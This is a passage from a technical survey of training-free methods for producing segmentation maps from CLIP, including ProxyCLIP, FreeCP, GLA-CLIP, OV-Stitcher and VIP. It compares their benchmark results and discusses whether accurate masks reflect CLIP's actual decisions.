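An outlier token is one possible reason for a bright spot that appears whatever the word. Another is that the vectors for "dog", "sofa" and "grass" have a large part in common, so every map contains the map of that part. On this view, one can remove some of the noise by comparing the texts with each other, without changing the image encoder.

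### The map of an empty text

In the CLIP Surgery paper, Li and colleagues gave the text encoder an empty string, which contains only the start and end markers. The resulting map had spots in much the same places as the maps for real class names. They conclude that the spots come from features unrelated to any particular class. They argue that each class uses only a few of CLIP's features and that the many others show up as noise.

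The example images support this better than the accompanying measurement does. On PASCAL Context, Li and colleagues found that the class maps were closer to the empty-text map than to a map of zeros. But unrelated maps could also be closer to each other than to zeros. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two unrelated maps differ by a third per pixel on average, while each differs from a map of zeros by a half.

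Better evidence comes from the text vectors themselves. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LoCo*, a method for listing everything in a picture, compared the class names of four datasets with each other. The average cosine between two names was 0.76 to 0.81. Let $m$ be the average text vector and $d_k$ what distinguishes class $k$ from it, so that $t_k=m+d_k$. With cosines this high, $m$ accounts for roughly four fifths of a text vector's squared length. The score of a patch vector $f_i$ splits in the same way:

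$$\langle f_i,t_k\rangle=\langle f_i,m\rangle+\langle f_i,d_k\rangle$$

The term $\langle f_i,m\rangle$ is the class-shared component. It distorts a map only if it varies across patches, since rescaling the map removes a constant. The empty-text maps suggest that it does vary.

### Subtracting the shared component

CLIP Surgery estimates the shared component from the list of class names and subtracts it. The patch and text vectors have length one, $c$ is a channel, and $K$ is the number of classes.

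1. Multiply the patch and text vectors channel by channel: $F_{ikc}=f_{ic}\,t_{kc}$.
2. Average over the classes with weights $w_k$: $R_{ic}=\frac1K\sum_k w_k F_{ikc}$.
3. Subtract the average and add up the channels: $s_i'(t_k)=\sum_c\,(F_{ikc}-R_{ic})$.

The weights come from CLIP's score for the whole image. If $p_k$ is the softmax of these scores over the classes, after multiplication by $\tau=2$, then $w_k=p_k/\bar p$. The mean $\bar p$ is $1/K$, so $w_k/K=p_k$. Adding up the channels turns each product back into an ordinary score, which gives

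$$s_i'(t_k)=s_i(t_k)-\sum_j p_j\,s_i(t_j)$$

The subtracted sum is the same for every class at patch $i$, so subtracting it doesn't change which class scores highest there. Li and colleagues leave out the step when they label every pixel. But the sum varies from patch to patch, so subtracting it changes the map of a single class.

The weights are meant to counter the false responses that a prominent object can cause in the maps of other classes. With $\tau=2$ the weights are nearly equal, since a class whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets only $e^{0.2}\approx 1.22$ times its weight. Contrast on COCO varied by only 0.12 percentage points for $\tau$ from 1 to 10.

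An example with two classes, three patches and equal weights:

| Patch | "dog" | "grass" | Mean | "dog" corrected | "grass" corrected | Winner, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 | dog |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | tie |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.01 | grass |

When the original "dog" map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the third patch scores 0.5. It scores 0 in the corrected map, so the correction removes the false response, but it doesn't change any patch's label.

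The correction depends on the list of class names. If "dog" and "puppy" were the only classes, it would remove most of the evidence for the dog itself. With "dog" alone, it would leave zero everywhere, so for a single prompt Li and colleagues subtract the score of the empty text instead.

### How much the subtraction helps

On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, the correction raises mean score contrast from 31.15% to 34.32% and mIoU from 43.47 to 46.28. CLIP Surgery's change to the attention had already raised the contrast by 48 points, so at least once the attention is fixed, the shared component explains only a small part of the original fault. Li and colleagues didn't test the subtraction on unmodified CLIP. It might help more there, because background patches that score high for every text would produce an inverted map.

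Gandelsman and colleagues apply the same logic when they subtract an average map, but they use a fixed list of classes, so the result doesn't depend on which other names a user lists.

The subtraction helps more in deciding which classes an image contains. Li and colleagues apply it to the class token for this task, and mean average precision on NUS-Wide, a collection of web photos, rises from 35.58% to 47.19%. Average precision depends on how the images are ranked for each class. A component that raises all scores in one image distorts this ranking, just as a component that raises all scores at one patch distorts a map.

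### Removing classes that aren't in the picture

To change the labels, a method has to treat the classes differently. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Class Purification for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, remove names from the list. An ADE20K image contains 9.9 of the 150 classes on average, so about 140 names can only cause errors. Their method, FreeCP, also smooths each class map with CLIP's own attention, averaged over layers. They tested how the list affects this smoothing (mIoU):

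| Maps | VOC | Context | COCO-Object | Cityscapes | ADE20K | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not smoothed, full list | 59.4 | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.0 | 15.6 | 22.1 |
| Smoothed, full list | 24.0 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 23.3 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Smoothed, only classes in the image | 72.0 | 50.7 | 42.9 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 42.5 |

The last row is an upper bound because it uses the true labels to choose the class names. With the full list of class names, smoothing spreads the responses of absent classes and makes the result worse than no smoothing.

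FreeCP has to guess which classes are absent. It compares each class map $X$ with its smoothed version $Y$, using a form of IoU that works without a threshold on the pixels:

$$\mathrm{SC}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i X_iY_i}{\sum_i (X_i+Y_i-X_iY_i)}$$

If this value is too low, FreeCP drops the class. Chen and colleagues argue that smoothing changes the map of an absent class more than the map of a present one. But the formula also gives weak maps low values. If a map has the value $x$ everywhere and smoothing doesn't change it, the result is $x/(2-x)$, which is 0.67 for $x=0.8$ and 0.05 for $x=0.1$. The test may therefore work largely by removing classes with weak responses.

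A second step handles overlapping classes such as "river" and "water". FreeCP groups classes whose smoothed maps cover nearly the same area, cuts that area out of the image and encodes it separately. It then compares the result with a language model's detailed descriptions of each class, keeps the best match and sets the other classes in the group to zero in that area only.

SCLIP averages 33.1 over the table's six datasets in Chen and colleagues' setup. Removing absent classes raises this to 35.5, and the second step raises it to 35.8. SCLIP's published scores average 31.8 on the same datasets, so about a third of FreeCP's apparent gain over them comes from the setup, which includes larger images and windows. Chen and colleagues also choose the thresholds for each dataset from what they know about its classes, which is harder for a user with an arbitrary list of classes.

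FreeCP raises MaskCLIP's mean over the usual eight test sets from 30.3 to 41.2, close to the 42.0 to 42.2 that GEM, ClearCLIP and SCLIP reach. This is probably because the smoothing gives MaskCLIP the averaging over similar patches that the other three already had.

### Adapting the text vectors to the picture

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Anchoring*, have a different complaint about the text vectors, which is that they are too general. The vector for "dog" describes dogs of every kind, while the picture shows one particular dog. A map may then show only the most typical parts, such as the head. Their method, published in August 2026, moves the text vector towards patches from the same image:

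1. Give each patch its best-matching class, and record the margin between that class and the runner-up.
2. For each class, select the 10% of its patches with the largest margins, but at least $K_{\min}$ patches. Leave the text vector unchanged if the class has fewer than $K_{\min}$.
3. Average the selected patches, weighted by margin, into a prototype $v_k$.
4. Replace the text vector with $t_k'=(1-\mu_k)\,t_k+\mu_k v_k$, where $\mu_k$ grows with the number of selected patches up to a limit.

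This can change the winner because each class moves in its own direction. With $u_j$ for the weights of the selected patches, and before division by the vectors' lengths, the new score is

$$\langle f_i,t_k'\rangle=(1-\mu_k)\langle f_i,t_k\rangle+\mu_k\sum_j u_j\langle f_i,f_j\rangle$$

The last term compares patches with patches, so a patch gets a higher score if it resembles those that most clearly fit the name. This can extend a label from a dog's head to its body, much as self-self attention does. It can also spread a mistake if the first round confidently labels a brown sofa "dog".

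The change probably also puts absent classes at a disadvantage. Suppose all vectors have length one, the patches have a cosine of 0.7 with the prototype, and the patches and prototype each have a cosine of 0.25 with the text. With $\mu_k=0.1$, a patch's cosine with the new text vector rises to 0.32. For a class with too few patches to form a prototype, the cosine stays at 0.25.

The minimum number of patches matters a great deal. On VOC with background, the full method raises the score of ProxyCLIP, which uses a second vision model, from 61.3 to 67.2. Without the minimum, selecting a fixed share of each class's patches gives scores between 50.5 and 61.2, and larger shares do worse. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the less reliable patches that a larger share includes. But with the minimum, even the largest share gives 67.1, so prototypes made from very few patches are a more likely cause.

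The mean over eight test sets rises by 0.8 to 2.2 points for the six methods Ma and colleagues tried. NACLIP gains the most, from 39.0 to 41.2, but the NACLIP paper reported a mean of 39.4, which would reduce the gain to 1.8. They also set $K_{\min}$ and the upper limit of $\mu_k$ separately for each dataset.

### Letting only incompatible classes compete

A patch can show a dog and an animal at once, yet an ordinary softmax makes these two names compete. In LoCo, a language model lists which names can apply to the same spot, and each class competes only with the others. If $\mathcal{A}_k^-$ is the set of classes incompatible with class $k$, its score at patch $i$ is

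$$y_{ik}=\frac{e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ik}/\tau}+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{A}_k^-}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},\qquad \tau=\tfrac1{40}$$

Suppose a patch has a cosine of 0.262 with "car" and 0.260 with both "dog" and "animal". An ordinary softmax gives 0.35 to "car" and 0.32 to each of the others. LoCo still gives 0.35 to "car", which is compared with both other classes, but gives 0.48 each to "dog" and "animal", which are compared only with "car". "Dog" and "animal" now score highest, because LoCo favours names with many compatible neighbours.

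Li, Han and colleagues test LoCo on naming the classes in an image rather than on producing masks. They take each class's highest score over all patches and average the results over four datasets. F1 in the table combines the share of predicted classes that are correct with the share of classes in the image that the method finds.

| Competition between classes | F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
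| None | 53.1 | 62.8 |
| All classes | 56.6 | 65.5 |
| Incompatible classes only | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| Compatible pairs chosen at random | 52.9 | 61.5 |

Most of the gain comes from having any competition between classes. This fits the idea of a shared component, because a softmax cancels any amount added equally to every class at a patch. But the softmax also stretches small differences, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the cancellation. The exact list of compatible names matters little. F1 stayed between 58.1 and 58.5 with lists from four language models, even though the lists differed considerably.

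### Prompts, class names and the background

Longer descriptions make little difference. On ADE20K, Chen and colleagues replaced the usual template with descriptions from Vicuna, an open language model, and the scores of four methods rose by 0 to 0.6 points. Descriptions from GPT-3.5 lowered the scores by 0 to 0.8 points.

The choice of class names can matter much more. SCLIP scores almost eight points lower on VOC without its renamed classes. Two methods are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same class names and the same images.

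On VOC, removing absent classes also helps much more when the test includes a background class. FreeCP raises ClearCLIP's score from 51.8 to 64.5 with background, but only from 80.9 to 81.5 without it. Many false labels evidently lie on background pixels. On PASCAL Context, the gain is about three points with or without background.

### When the named object is absent

If someone searches for a dog in a picture without one, a rescaled map still has a brightest point, and choosing the best class still assigns every pixel a class from the list. *LoCo*'s softmax doesn't help if "dog" is the only class, because a single class always gets a score of 1.

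*Test-time Contrastive Concepts for Open-world Semantic Segmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2024) adds a label for everything the user didn't name. To assign it, the paper proposes extra queries that contrast with the named object, such as "grass" for a dog, rather than a minimum cosine similarity. Pixels that match an extra query better than the object's name are ignored.

A minimum cosine similarity is a poor way to separate present classes from absent ones with CLIP. For whole images, Li, Han and colleagues report an average score of 0.175 (standard deviation 0.032) for classes that are present and 0.138 (standard deviation 0.024) for absent ones. If both follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages would miss about 28% of the present classes and accept about 22% of the absent ones. In a picture with 10 of 150 classes, it would accept about 7 correct names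 and 31 wrong ones.

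## Sixth view: CLIP can name regions but needs another model to outline them

In the earlier views, the repair lies inside CLIP. According to the sixth view, CLIP's values match the right names well enough, but its patch vectors are a poor guide to which patches belong together. Training on captions rewarded CLIP for recognising a dog and a sofa, but not for finding the boundary between them. Another network should therefore do the grouping, usually DINO, which gives patches on similar objects similar vectors, or SAM (Segment Anything Model), which learned from object masks and outlines objects without naming them.

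### ProxyCLIP: another encoder's similarities, CLIP's values

ProxyCLIP (2024), by the researchers behind ClearCLIP, replaces the attention weights in CLIP's last block with weights from a second encoder, usually DINO. *Looking Beyond the Window* gives the steps:

1. Run the image through both encoders. Keep the values $V$ from CLIP's last block and the patch features $F$ from DINO.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of DINO patches, $S=FF^{\top}$.
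3. Subtract a multiple of the average similarity $\bar S$ and rescale:

$$A_{ij}=\gamma\,(S_{ij}-\beta\,\bar S)$$

4. Give pairs with a negative $A_{ij}$ a weight of zero, and apply a softmax to the rest.
5. Average CLIP's values with these weights, apply the output projection and compare the result with the class names. As in ClearCLIP, the residual addition and the feed-forward step drop out.

DINO's patches are 8 pixels wide and CLIP's are 16, so the two grids don't match. According to Kombol and colleagues, ProxyCLIP uses bilinear interpolation to align them.

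Suppose a dog patch has a similarity of 1.0 with itself, 0.7 with another dog patch, 0.2 with the lawn and 0.1 with the sky. A softmax over these numbers would give the lawn and sky a third of the weight between them. With the illustrative values $\bar S=0.4$, $\beta=1.2$ and $\gamma=3$, the threshold is 0.48, so the lawn and sky get no weight and the two dog patches get 0.71 and 0.29.

Good similarities are not enough if the weights stay spread out, as the entmax results also showed for CLIP's own similarities. In an ablation in *Looking Beyond the Window*, DINO's similarities without a threshold or rescaling gave a mean mIoU of only 30.8 over the usual eight test sets.

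The weights do not depend on the text. Before the final normalisation, a patch's score for "dog" is a weighted average of CLIP's value-only scores for the patches with similar DINO features, so all the evidence for the name comes from CLIP.

### How much does the second encoder help?

In *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran CLIP's own attention types and several second encoders in ProxyCLIP's code. The table gives the mean mIoU over the eight test sets. MAE is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and the ViT-H/14 is an OpenCLIP model.

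| Source of the attention weights | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, query-key | 26.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| CLIP, query-query | 38.7 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| CLIP, key-key | 37.9 | 35.2 | 35.7 |
| CLIP, value-value | 35.8 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| MAE | 36.7 | 35.8 | 38.3 |
| SAM | 40.8 | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| DINOv2 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| DINO | 42.3 | 42.9 | 44.4 |

DINO beats CLIP's best self-self attention by 3.6 points with ViT-B/16 and by about 7.5 points with the two larger models. Scores with DINO rise as CLIP gets larger, while scores with query-query attention fall. This supports the earlier finding that the values in large CLIP models are sound but the similarities between their patches have deteriorated.

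A second encoder doesn't always help. With ViT-B/16, MAE does worse than CLIP's own queries, evidently because its features don't group patches by what they show. SAM does worse than DINO with all three models, although it learned from masks. This is probably because SAM learned to separate individual objects, whereas this task benefits from linking objects of the same kind, such as two dogs.

Replacing query-key attention with DINO's similarities adds 15.6 points with ViT-B/16. Query-query attention alone adds 12.0 points, or 77% of that gain, but with ViT-L/14 it achieves only about half of the gain. These shares would understate what CLIP can do by itself if its similarities went through an ordinary softmax while DINO's had the threshold.

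### What perfect outlines would bring

If CLIP's only weakness is outlining, it should do very well when given the correct outlines. In a 2025 workshop paper, *What Holds Back Open-Vocabulary Segmentation?*, Šarić, Martinović and colleagues tested this on ADE20K. They took dense features from frozen CLIP models, using MaskCLIP's method for the vision transformers, averaged them inside each true mask and picked the closest class name.

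Their measure is panoptic quality, which treats each object as a separate segment. A predicted segment counts as a true positive (TP) if its class is right and its IoU with a true segment exceeds 0.5. With FP for the remaining predictions and FN for the true segments without a match,

$$\mathrm{PQ}=\frac{\sum_{\mathrm{TP}}\mathrm{IoU}}{|\mathrm{TP}|+\tfrac12|\mathrm{FP}|+\tfrac12|\mathrm{FN}|}$$

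With perfect masks every IoU is 1, so the score depends only on the names. If CLIP recognises 6 of 10 chairs and also labels 2 stools as chairs, the score for "chair" is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 67%.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 27.0, averaged over classes, and the best model, an OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-Large (a convolutional network), scored 41.8. A network with the same type of backbone, trained on ADE20K's masks, scored almost 8 points higher than the best model, even though it had to find the outlines itself. CLIP makes many mistakes in naming regions, which contradicts the sixth view's claim that it can name them.

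The test may underestimate some models, though. ViT-L/14 scored only 12.5, and Šarić and colleagues suspect that MaskCLIP reads out unreliable features from it. ClearCLIP had more than doubled MaskCLIP's segmentation score with this encoder by removing the residual and the feed-forward step. A better readout might therefore raise the score without any change in what CLIP has learned.

Šarić and colleagues also analysed two systems that require training, FC-CLIP and MAFT+. Both learn from COCO's annotations to propose masks, and use CLIP features to name them. The first row below shows the results when the true masks are used to choose the best proposals.

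| Correction using the true annotations | FC-CLIP | MAFT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Best proposals chosen | 36.7 | 33.7 |
| Best proposals, outlines corrected | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Best proposals, names corrected | 66.4 | 58.1 |

In both systems, correcting the names helps more than correcting the outlines. The measure favours this result, because it accepts any outline with an IoU above 0.5 but never accepts a wrong name. Still, a second model that only supplies outlines can't remove the larger source of error.

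Some of the errors come from the datasets' labelling rules. COCO labels a pillow on a bed as part of the bed, while ADE20K labels it "pillow" and other pillows "cushion". A system that learned from COCO's masks is unlikely to outline the pillow separately, and the word alone doesn't indicate to CLIP which rule applies.

### Feeding CLIP's predictions back

The method of Chi and colleagues, FSA (feedback self-adaptive attention), uses CLIP's guesses about the names to improve the grouping. Two patches with similar scores for all the classes probably show the same thing, even if the attention layer gives them little weight. FSA works on the last block:

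1. Compute the class scores with the initial attention $A$, and again with uniform attention that gives every patch the same weight. Subtract the second set of scores from the first, so that what remains depends on the attention pattern, and turn the result into class probabilities $y_i$ for each patch.
2. Measure how much the probabilities of two patches differ, and convert this into a similarity:

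$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{KL}(y_i\,\Vert\,y_j)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.

3. For each patch, apply a softmax to its similarities and keep the best matches until their weights add up to 0.45. Discard the others.
4. Replace each remaining $S_{ij}$ with $S_{ij}e^{2S_{ij}}$ and apply a softmax to get the feedback attention $B$.
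5. Average CLIP's values with the combined weights $\tfrac13(BA+AB+B)$.

The exponential in step 4 is essential. Similarities lie between 0 and 1, so an ordinary softmax would give a perfect match only 1.6 times the weight of a patch with a similarity of 0.5. After the rescaling, the ratio is about 400. Adding the feedback to ProxyCLIP without the rescaling lowers the mean from 42.3 to 38.2, while the full method raises the mean to 43.3.

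With ViT-B/16, FSA raises MaskCLIP's mean by 7.9 points, SCLIP's by 2.4 and ClearCLIP's by 0.7. MaskCLIP gains the most because it has no averaging between patches. The feedback can't correct a mistake that a whole region shares. If every patch of a brown sofa is labelled "dog", the predictions are already consistent. Chi and colleagues report that repeating the loop brings no further improvement.

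### Windows and resolution

CLIP's vision transformers perform poorly on images much larger than those they were trained on. In the test with perfect masks, Šarić and colleagues encoded whole images and stretched the position embeddings to fit. ViT-B/16's score fell from 27.0 at 512 pixels to 19.6 at up to 800 by 1,333 pixels. ConvNeXt-Large, which has no position embeddings, improved from 32.8 to 41.8.

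Most segmentation methods therefore slide a window across the image and average the scores where windows overlap. But a window may contain only grey asphalt, with no kerb or car to show whether it is a road or a pavement. The next window may contain the kerb and get a different label. *Looking Beyond the Window* measures these mismatches with a boundary error rate, the share of pixels near window borders whose predicted labels differ across the border even though the true labels are the same. ProxyCLIP's rate is high, and its maps sometimes show the window grid.

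GLA-CLIP, the method in *Looking Beyond the Window*, collects DINO's features and CLIP's values from every window, so each patch can draw on all of them. With $L$ windows of $N$ patches, it compares each patch with $LN$ patches. This alone isn't enough, because patches still tend to score as more similar to those in their own window, even than to a patch that shows the same spot in an overlapping window. The bias arises because DINO computes features separately in each window, so they carry traces of their surroundings.

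To counter this bias, GLA-CLIP replaces each query with an average. It gathers all patches in any window whose cosine similarity with the query exceeds 0.6, averages them, and repeats the search once with the average as the new query. If $\mathcal P_i$ is the set it gathers for patch $i$, the attention scores before masking and softmax are

$$A_{ij}=w_i\,(S_{ij}-u\,\bar S_i),\qquad u=1+0.3\log(1+L),\qquad w_i=1+\frac{30}{|\mathcal P_i|}$$

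where $\bar S_i$ is the average similarity of the new query to all patches. More windows bring in more irrelevant patches, so the threshold rises from about 1.5 times the average with 4 windows to 2.1 times with 36. A patch on a small object with 10 close matches gets $w_i=4$, which concentrates its attention, while one with 300 matches gets 1.1.

GLA-CLIP raises ProxyCLIP's mean from 42.3 to 42.9, ClearCLIP's from 38.1 to 39.3 and SCLIP's from 38.2 to 39.8, each in the method's original setup. ClearCLIP and SCLIP use no second encoder, so sharing context between windows also helps CLIP alone.

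For ProxyCLIP, the setup makes more difference than the method. With GLA-CLIP, it scores 41.9 on images with a shorter side of 448 pixels and 448-pixel windows, 42.9 on the same image size with 336-pixel windows, and 44.0 on images with a shorter side of 336 pixels and 224-pixel windows. The class names also differ between the three setups, so window size doesn't explain the whole range.

*OV-Stitcher* restores the context one step earlier. It stops DINO before the attention step of its last layer, joins the queries, keys and values from all windows into one grid, and computes attention over the whole image. The features therefore already reflect distant patches when the method compares them. Masks from SAM 2, SAM's successor, then restrict which patches may share CLIP's values. This step builds on CorrCLIP, an earlier method that also restricts attention with SAM 2's masks.

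The paper's ablation uses six datasets, excluding the versions of VOC and Context that omit the background. On these six, joining the windows raises CorrCLIP's mean from 42.3 to 43.6, and adding 15 short descriptions of each class from a language model raises it to 44.5. Joining the windows in ProxyCLIP adds 1.0 point on the same datasets, slightly more than GLA-CLIP's 0.6. The effect is largest on Cityscapes, whose wide images need many windows.

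### Starting from dino.txt instead of CLIP

*VIP* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) argues for giving up CLIP's image encoder altogether. It starts from dino.txt, which keeps a DINO encoder frozen, adds two transformer blocks and learns to match their output with captions. The training averages the patch tokens into one image vector, so every final patch token directly affects the loss, unlike in CLIP. The current version uses DINOv3.

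When Zhu and colleagues replaced the attention in CLIP's last layer, the average similarity between patches and the right class name rose from 0.18 to 0.45. When they also replaced it in the second-to-last layer, the similarity fell to 0.15. In dino.txt, the similarity rose from 0.23 to almost 0.5 with one layer replaced and to 0.57 with two. They conclude from this that further improving CLIP's ability to locate concepts would break its match with text.

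This conclusion is too strong. CLIP Surgery avoided the same problem with its parallel path, which the comparison in *VIP* doesn't appear to include.

Unmodified dino.txt scores only 31.8 on the eight test sets. Repairing its attention raises its mean on four of them (VOC with background, COCO-Object, Cityscapes and ADE20K) from 25.4 to 38.0. SC-CLIP uses no second encoder and averages 42.1 on the same four with ViT-L/14. A spatially aware encoder with ordinary class names is therefore no better than a well-repaired CLIP.

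The rest of *VIP*'s improvement comes from the text. GPT-5 suggests 20 alternative names for each class, such as "double-decker bus" for "bus". Using them all lowers the mean slightly, to 37.6. *VIP* keeps a name only if its map changes less than the original name's map when DINOv3's attention smooths it, and if its strongest patches are less ambiguous between classes. This filter raises the mean to 46.7, and better ways of combining the maps and wording the prompts bring it to 51.3.

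*VIP* averages 52.4 across all eight test sets, the highest mean in the comparison. It chooses the names by running them over the whole test set, without labels, so a user with a single picture couldn't choose names this way. The published comparison also compares *VIP* using ViT-L with methods using the smaller ViT-B. With ViT-L/14, OV-Stitcher scores 51.6, only 0.8 points below *VIP*.

### Current results

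The table below covers the usual eight test sets with OpenAI's CLIP weights. It splits the ViT-B/16 means into the three sets with a background class and the five without. Most of the scores come from *OV-Stitcher* and Chi and colleagues. Trident also uses two extra models. It joins DINO-refined features from several windows, then applies SAM's attention to the whole image. "Clean-up" means each SAM 2 mask takes the label that most of its pixels have.

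| Method | Other vision models | With background, B/16 | Without background, B/16 | All eight, B/16 | All eight, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP alone** | | | | | |
| Unmodified CLIP | – | 11.0 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 5.2 |
| MaskCLIP | – | 29.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 13.9 |
| ClearCLIP | – | 39.1 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 34.4 |
| SCLIP | – | 40.0 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 29.0 |
| NACLIP | – | 41.4 | 38.2 | 39.4 | – |
| ResCLIP | – | 43.2 | 40.3 | 41.4 | 39.1 |
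| SC-CLIP | – | 46.4 | 42.4 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| SFP | – | 46.3 | 42.5 | 44.0 | – |
| **CLIP with another model** | | | | | |
| ProxyCLIP | DINO | 44.7 | 40.8 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| ProxyCLIP with FSA | DINO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| ProxyCLIP with GLA-CLIP | DINO | 46.7 | 42.4 | 44.0 | – |
| Trident | DINO, SAM | 48.9 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 45.1 |
| CorrCLIP, no clean-up | DINO, SAM 2 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 46.8 | – |
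| CorrCLIP | DINO, SAM 2 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| OV-Stitcher, no clean-up | DINO, SAM 2 | 52.3 | 46.9 | 48.9 | – |
| OV-Stitcher | DINO, SAM 2 | 54.1 | 48.6 | 50.7 | 51.6 |

The methods share the test sets, the measure and the CLIP weights, but not the image sizes, windows or class names. GLA-CLIP's three setups show that such differences can change a score by two points, so smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence that one method is better. For SFP, the table uses the VOC score in *VIP*, which agrees with the published mean, rather than the slightly lower one in *OV-Stitcher*.

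### How much of the accuracy is CLIP's own?

CLIP supplies all the names, since neither DINO nor SAM can match a patch with a word. With ViT-B/16, the best method without a second model scores 44.0, which is 87% of OV-Stitcher's 50.7. It improves on unmodified CLIP by 30.4 points, or 82% of OV-Stitcher's 37.1-point improvement. With ViT-L/14, the corresponding shares are 88% and 86%.

These figures are rough. Part of OV-Stitcher's lead comes from its class descriptions, which are unrelated to outlines, and a further 1.8 points come from the clean-up. CLIP's share would be smaller if we compared only the simplest methods, as in the earlier comparison of attention weights, where query-query attention in ViT-L/14 scored half as high as DINO. SC-CLIP does much better with the same encoder, probably because it also uses the middle layers.

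### Is the gap closing?

Researchers who use CLIP alone can reply that the second model makes up for a poor readout, and that better readouts keep narrowing the gap. The table supports them when the second model is DINO. In 2024, ProxyCLIP was 4.1 points ahead of SCLIP. SC-CLIP and SFP have since overtaken ProxyCLIP by more than 1.5 points with ViT-B/16, and SC-CLIP leads it by 2.3 points with ViT-L/14. Both methods also match ProxyCLIP with GLA-CLIP. Much of the grouping information that DINO supplied was evidently present in CLIP's earlier layers.

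So far, CLIP-only methods have not matched those that use SAM. OV-Stitcher leads the best CLIP-only method by 6.7 points with ViT-B/16 and by 6.4 with ViT-L/14, and the gap between the best methods of the two kinds has grown since 2024. Without the clean-up, the lead is still 4.9 points. TraceCLIP, from July 2026, doesn't change this, since its eight scores average 40.9. SAM learned from a large collection of object masks, while CLIP's training provides no comparable information about exact borders.

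However, adding SAM brings little or no benefit on aerial images. Zhu and colleagues also compared the methods on four sets of these images. CorrCLIP averaged 30.5, below SC-CLIP's 33.1 and ProxyCLIP's 34.2, while Trident reached 34.5. This is probably because SAM's masks fit fields, roofs and roads seen from above less well than objects in ordinary photographs.

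## Does an accurate mask show that the map is faithful to CLIP?

Some of the best outlines in the previous section come from SAM 2, which isn't used to compute CLIP's score. These outlines can't show why CLIP matched a photograph with "dog", because the evidence may lie outside the dog's outline.

### Three properties that can come apart

Mask agreement is how well a map matches the human-drawn outline of the named object. Decision faithfulness is how well the map shows which pixels CLIP's image-text score depends on. Testing it requires changing pixels and recomputing the score. Token locality is a property of the vectors behind the map, and measures how much a patch token describes its own patch rather than the rest of the image.

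Each of these properties can hold without the others. SAM's outline of a bird agrees with the human one even if CLIP recognised the bird by the lake around it. Covering parts of a picture and measuring how the score changes can reveal the important pixels, no matter how much information the patch tokens have exchanged. Before the first attention layer, a patch token contains only its own pixels and position, but CLIP can't match it with a word.

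*GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains the answers of larger vision-language models, makes a similar point about comparing maps with where people look. A map that agrees with human attention isn't necessarily faithful to the model, and a map that correctly shows an unexpected cue can score lower for it.

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. Gandelsman and colleagues used it to test whether CLIP relies on the background. They used the TextSpan descriptions of the attention heads to identify by hand those that specialise in places, then replaced the direct contributions of these heads with their averages. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-L/14 in percent.

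| Bird | Background | Unchanged | Place heads averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | water | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Waterbird | land | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Landbird | water | 47.7 | 72.9 |
| Landbird | land | 94.8 | 94.9 |

Unmodified CLIP correctly classifies fewer than half of the landbirds on water. Averaging the place heads raises this worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points and barely changes the results on matching backgrounds. Part of the gain may not depend on choosing place heads, since the best of five random choices of ten heads gives 57.7%. Worst-group accuracy rises less in other encoders, from 45.6% to 57.5% with ViT-B/16 (52.3% for the best random choice) and from 37.2% to 43.3% with ViT-H/14.

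About half of the background's influence remains. The gap between landbirds on land and on water shrinks from 47 points to 22, and the gap for waterbirds from 27 to 14. The remaining influence could reach the image vector through other heads, or through patches on the bird that have absorbed information about the water.

Suppose CLIP classifies a photo of a landbird on water by subtracting its "landbird" score from its "waterbird" score. The patches on the bird add −0.02 to this difference, and the patches on the water add +0.05. The total is +0.03, so CLIP predicts "waterbird", but without the water's contribution it would predict "landbird". A faithful map of this decision highlights the water and has an IoU of zero with the bird's outline. A map that highlighted the bird would have a high IoU but hide the reason for the mistake.

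Gandelsman and colleagues didn't score any maps on Waterbirds. Replacing a head's output with its average removes what the head takes from every patch, so their experiment shows that CLIP relies on the background, but not which patches carry this information to the class token.

### A contribution is not the effect of removing a patch

Patch contributions have a strong claim to faithfulness because they add up to the attention part of CLIP's real score. But they treat the attention weights as fixed, and the weights would change if a patch were missing. With one head, let $\alpha_i$ be the weight of patch $i$, $u_i$ its text score before weighting, and $S=\sum_j\alpha_j u_j$ the total. If we remove patch $i$ and the softmax shares out its weight among the others, the total changes by

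$$S_{-i}-S=\frac{\alpha_i\,(S-u_i)}{1-\alpha_i}$$

So removing a patch lowers the score only if its text score is above the weighted average. In the earlier three-patch example, the dog's tail contributes +0.01 to a total of 0.25, but its text score is only 0.1, so removing it raises the total to 0.267. The lawn contributes −0.06, and removing it raises the total by 0.19, about three times the size of its contribution.

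The mixing of patch tokens in earlier layers is a more serious problem. If a token on the bird has picked up information about the lake, the map places evidence from the lake on the bird, even if the map matches the bird's outline and its terms add up exactly.

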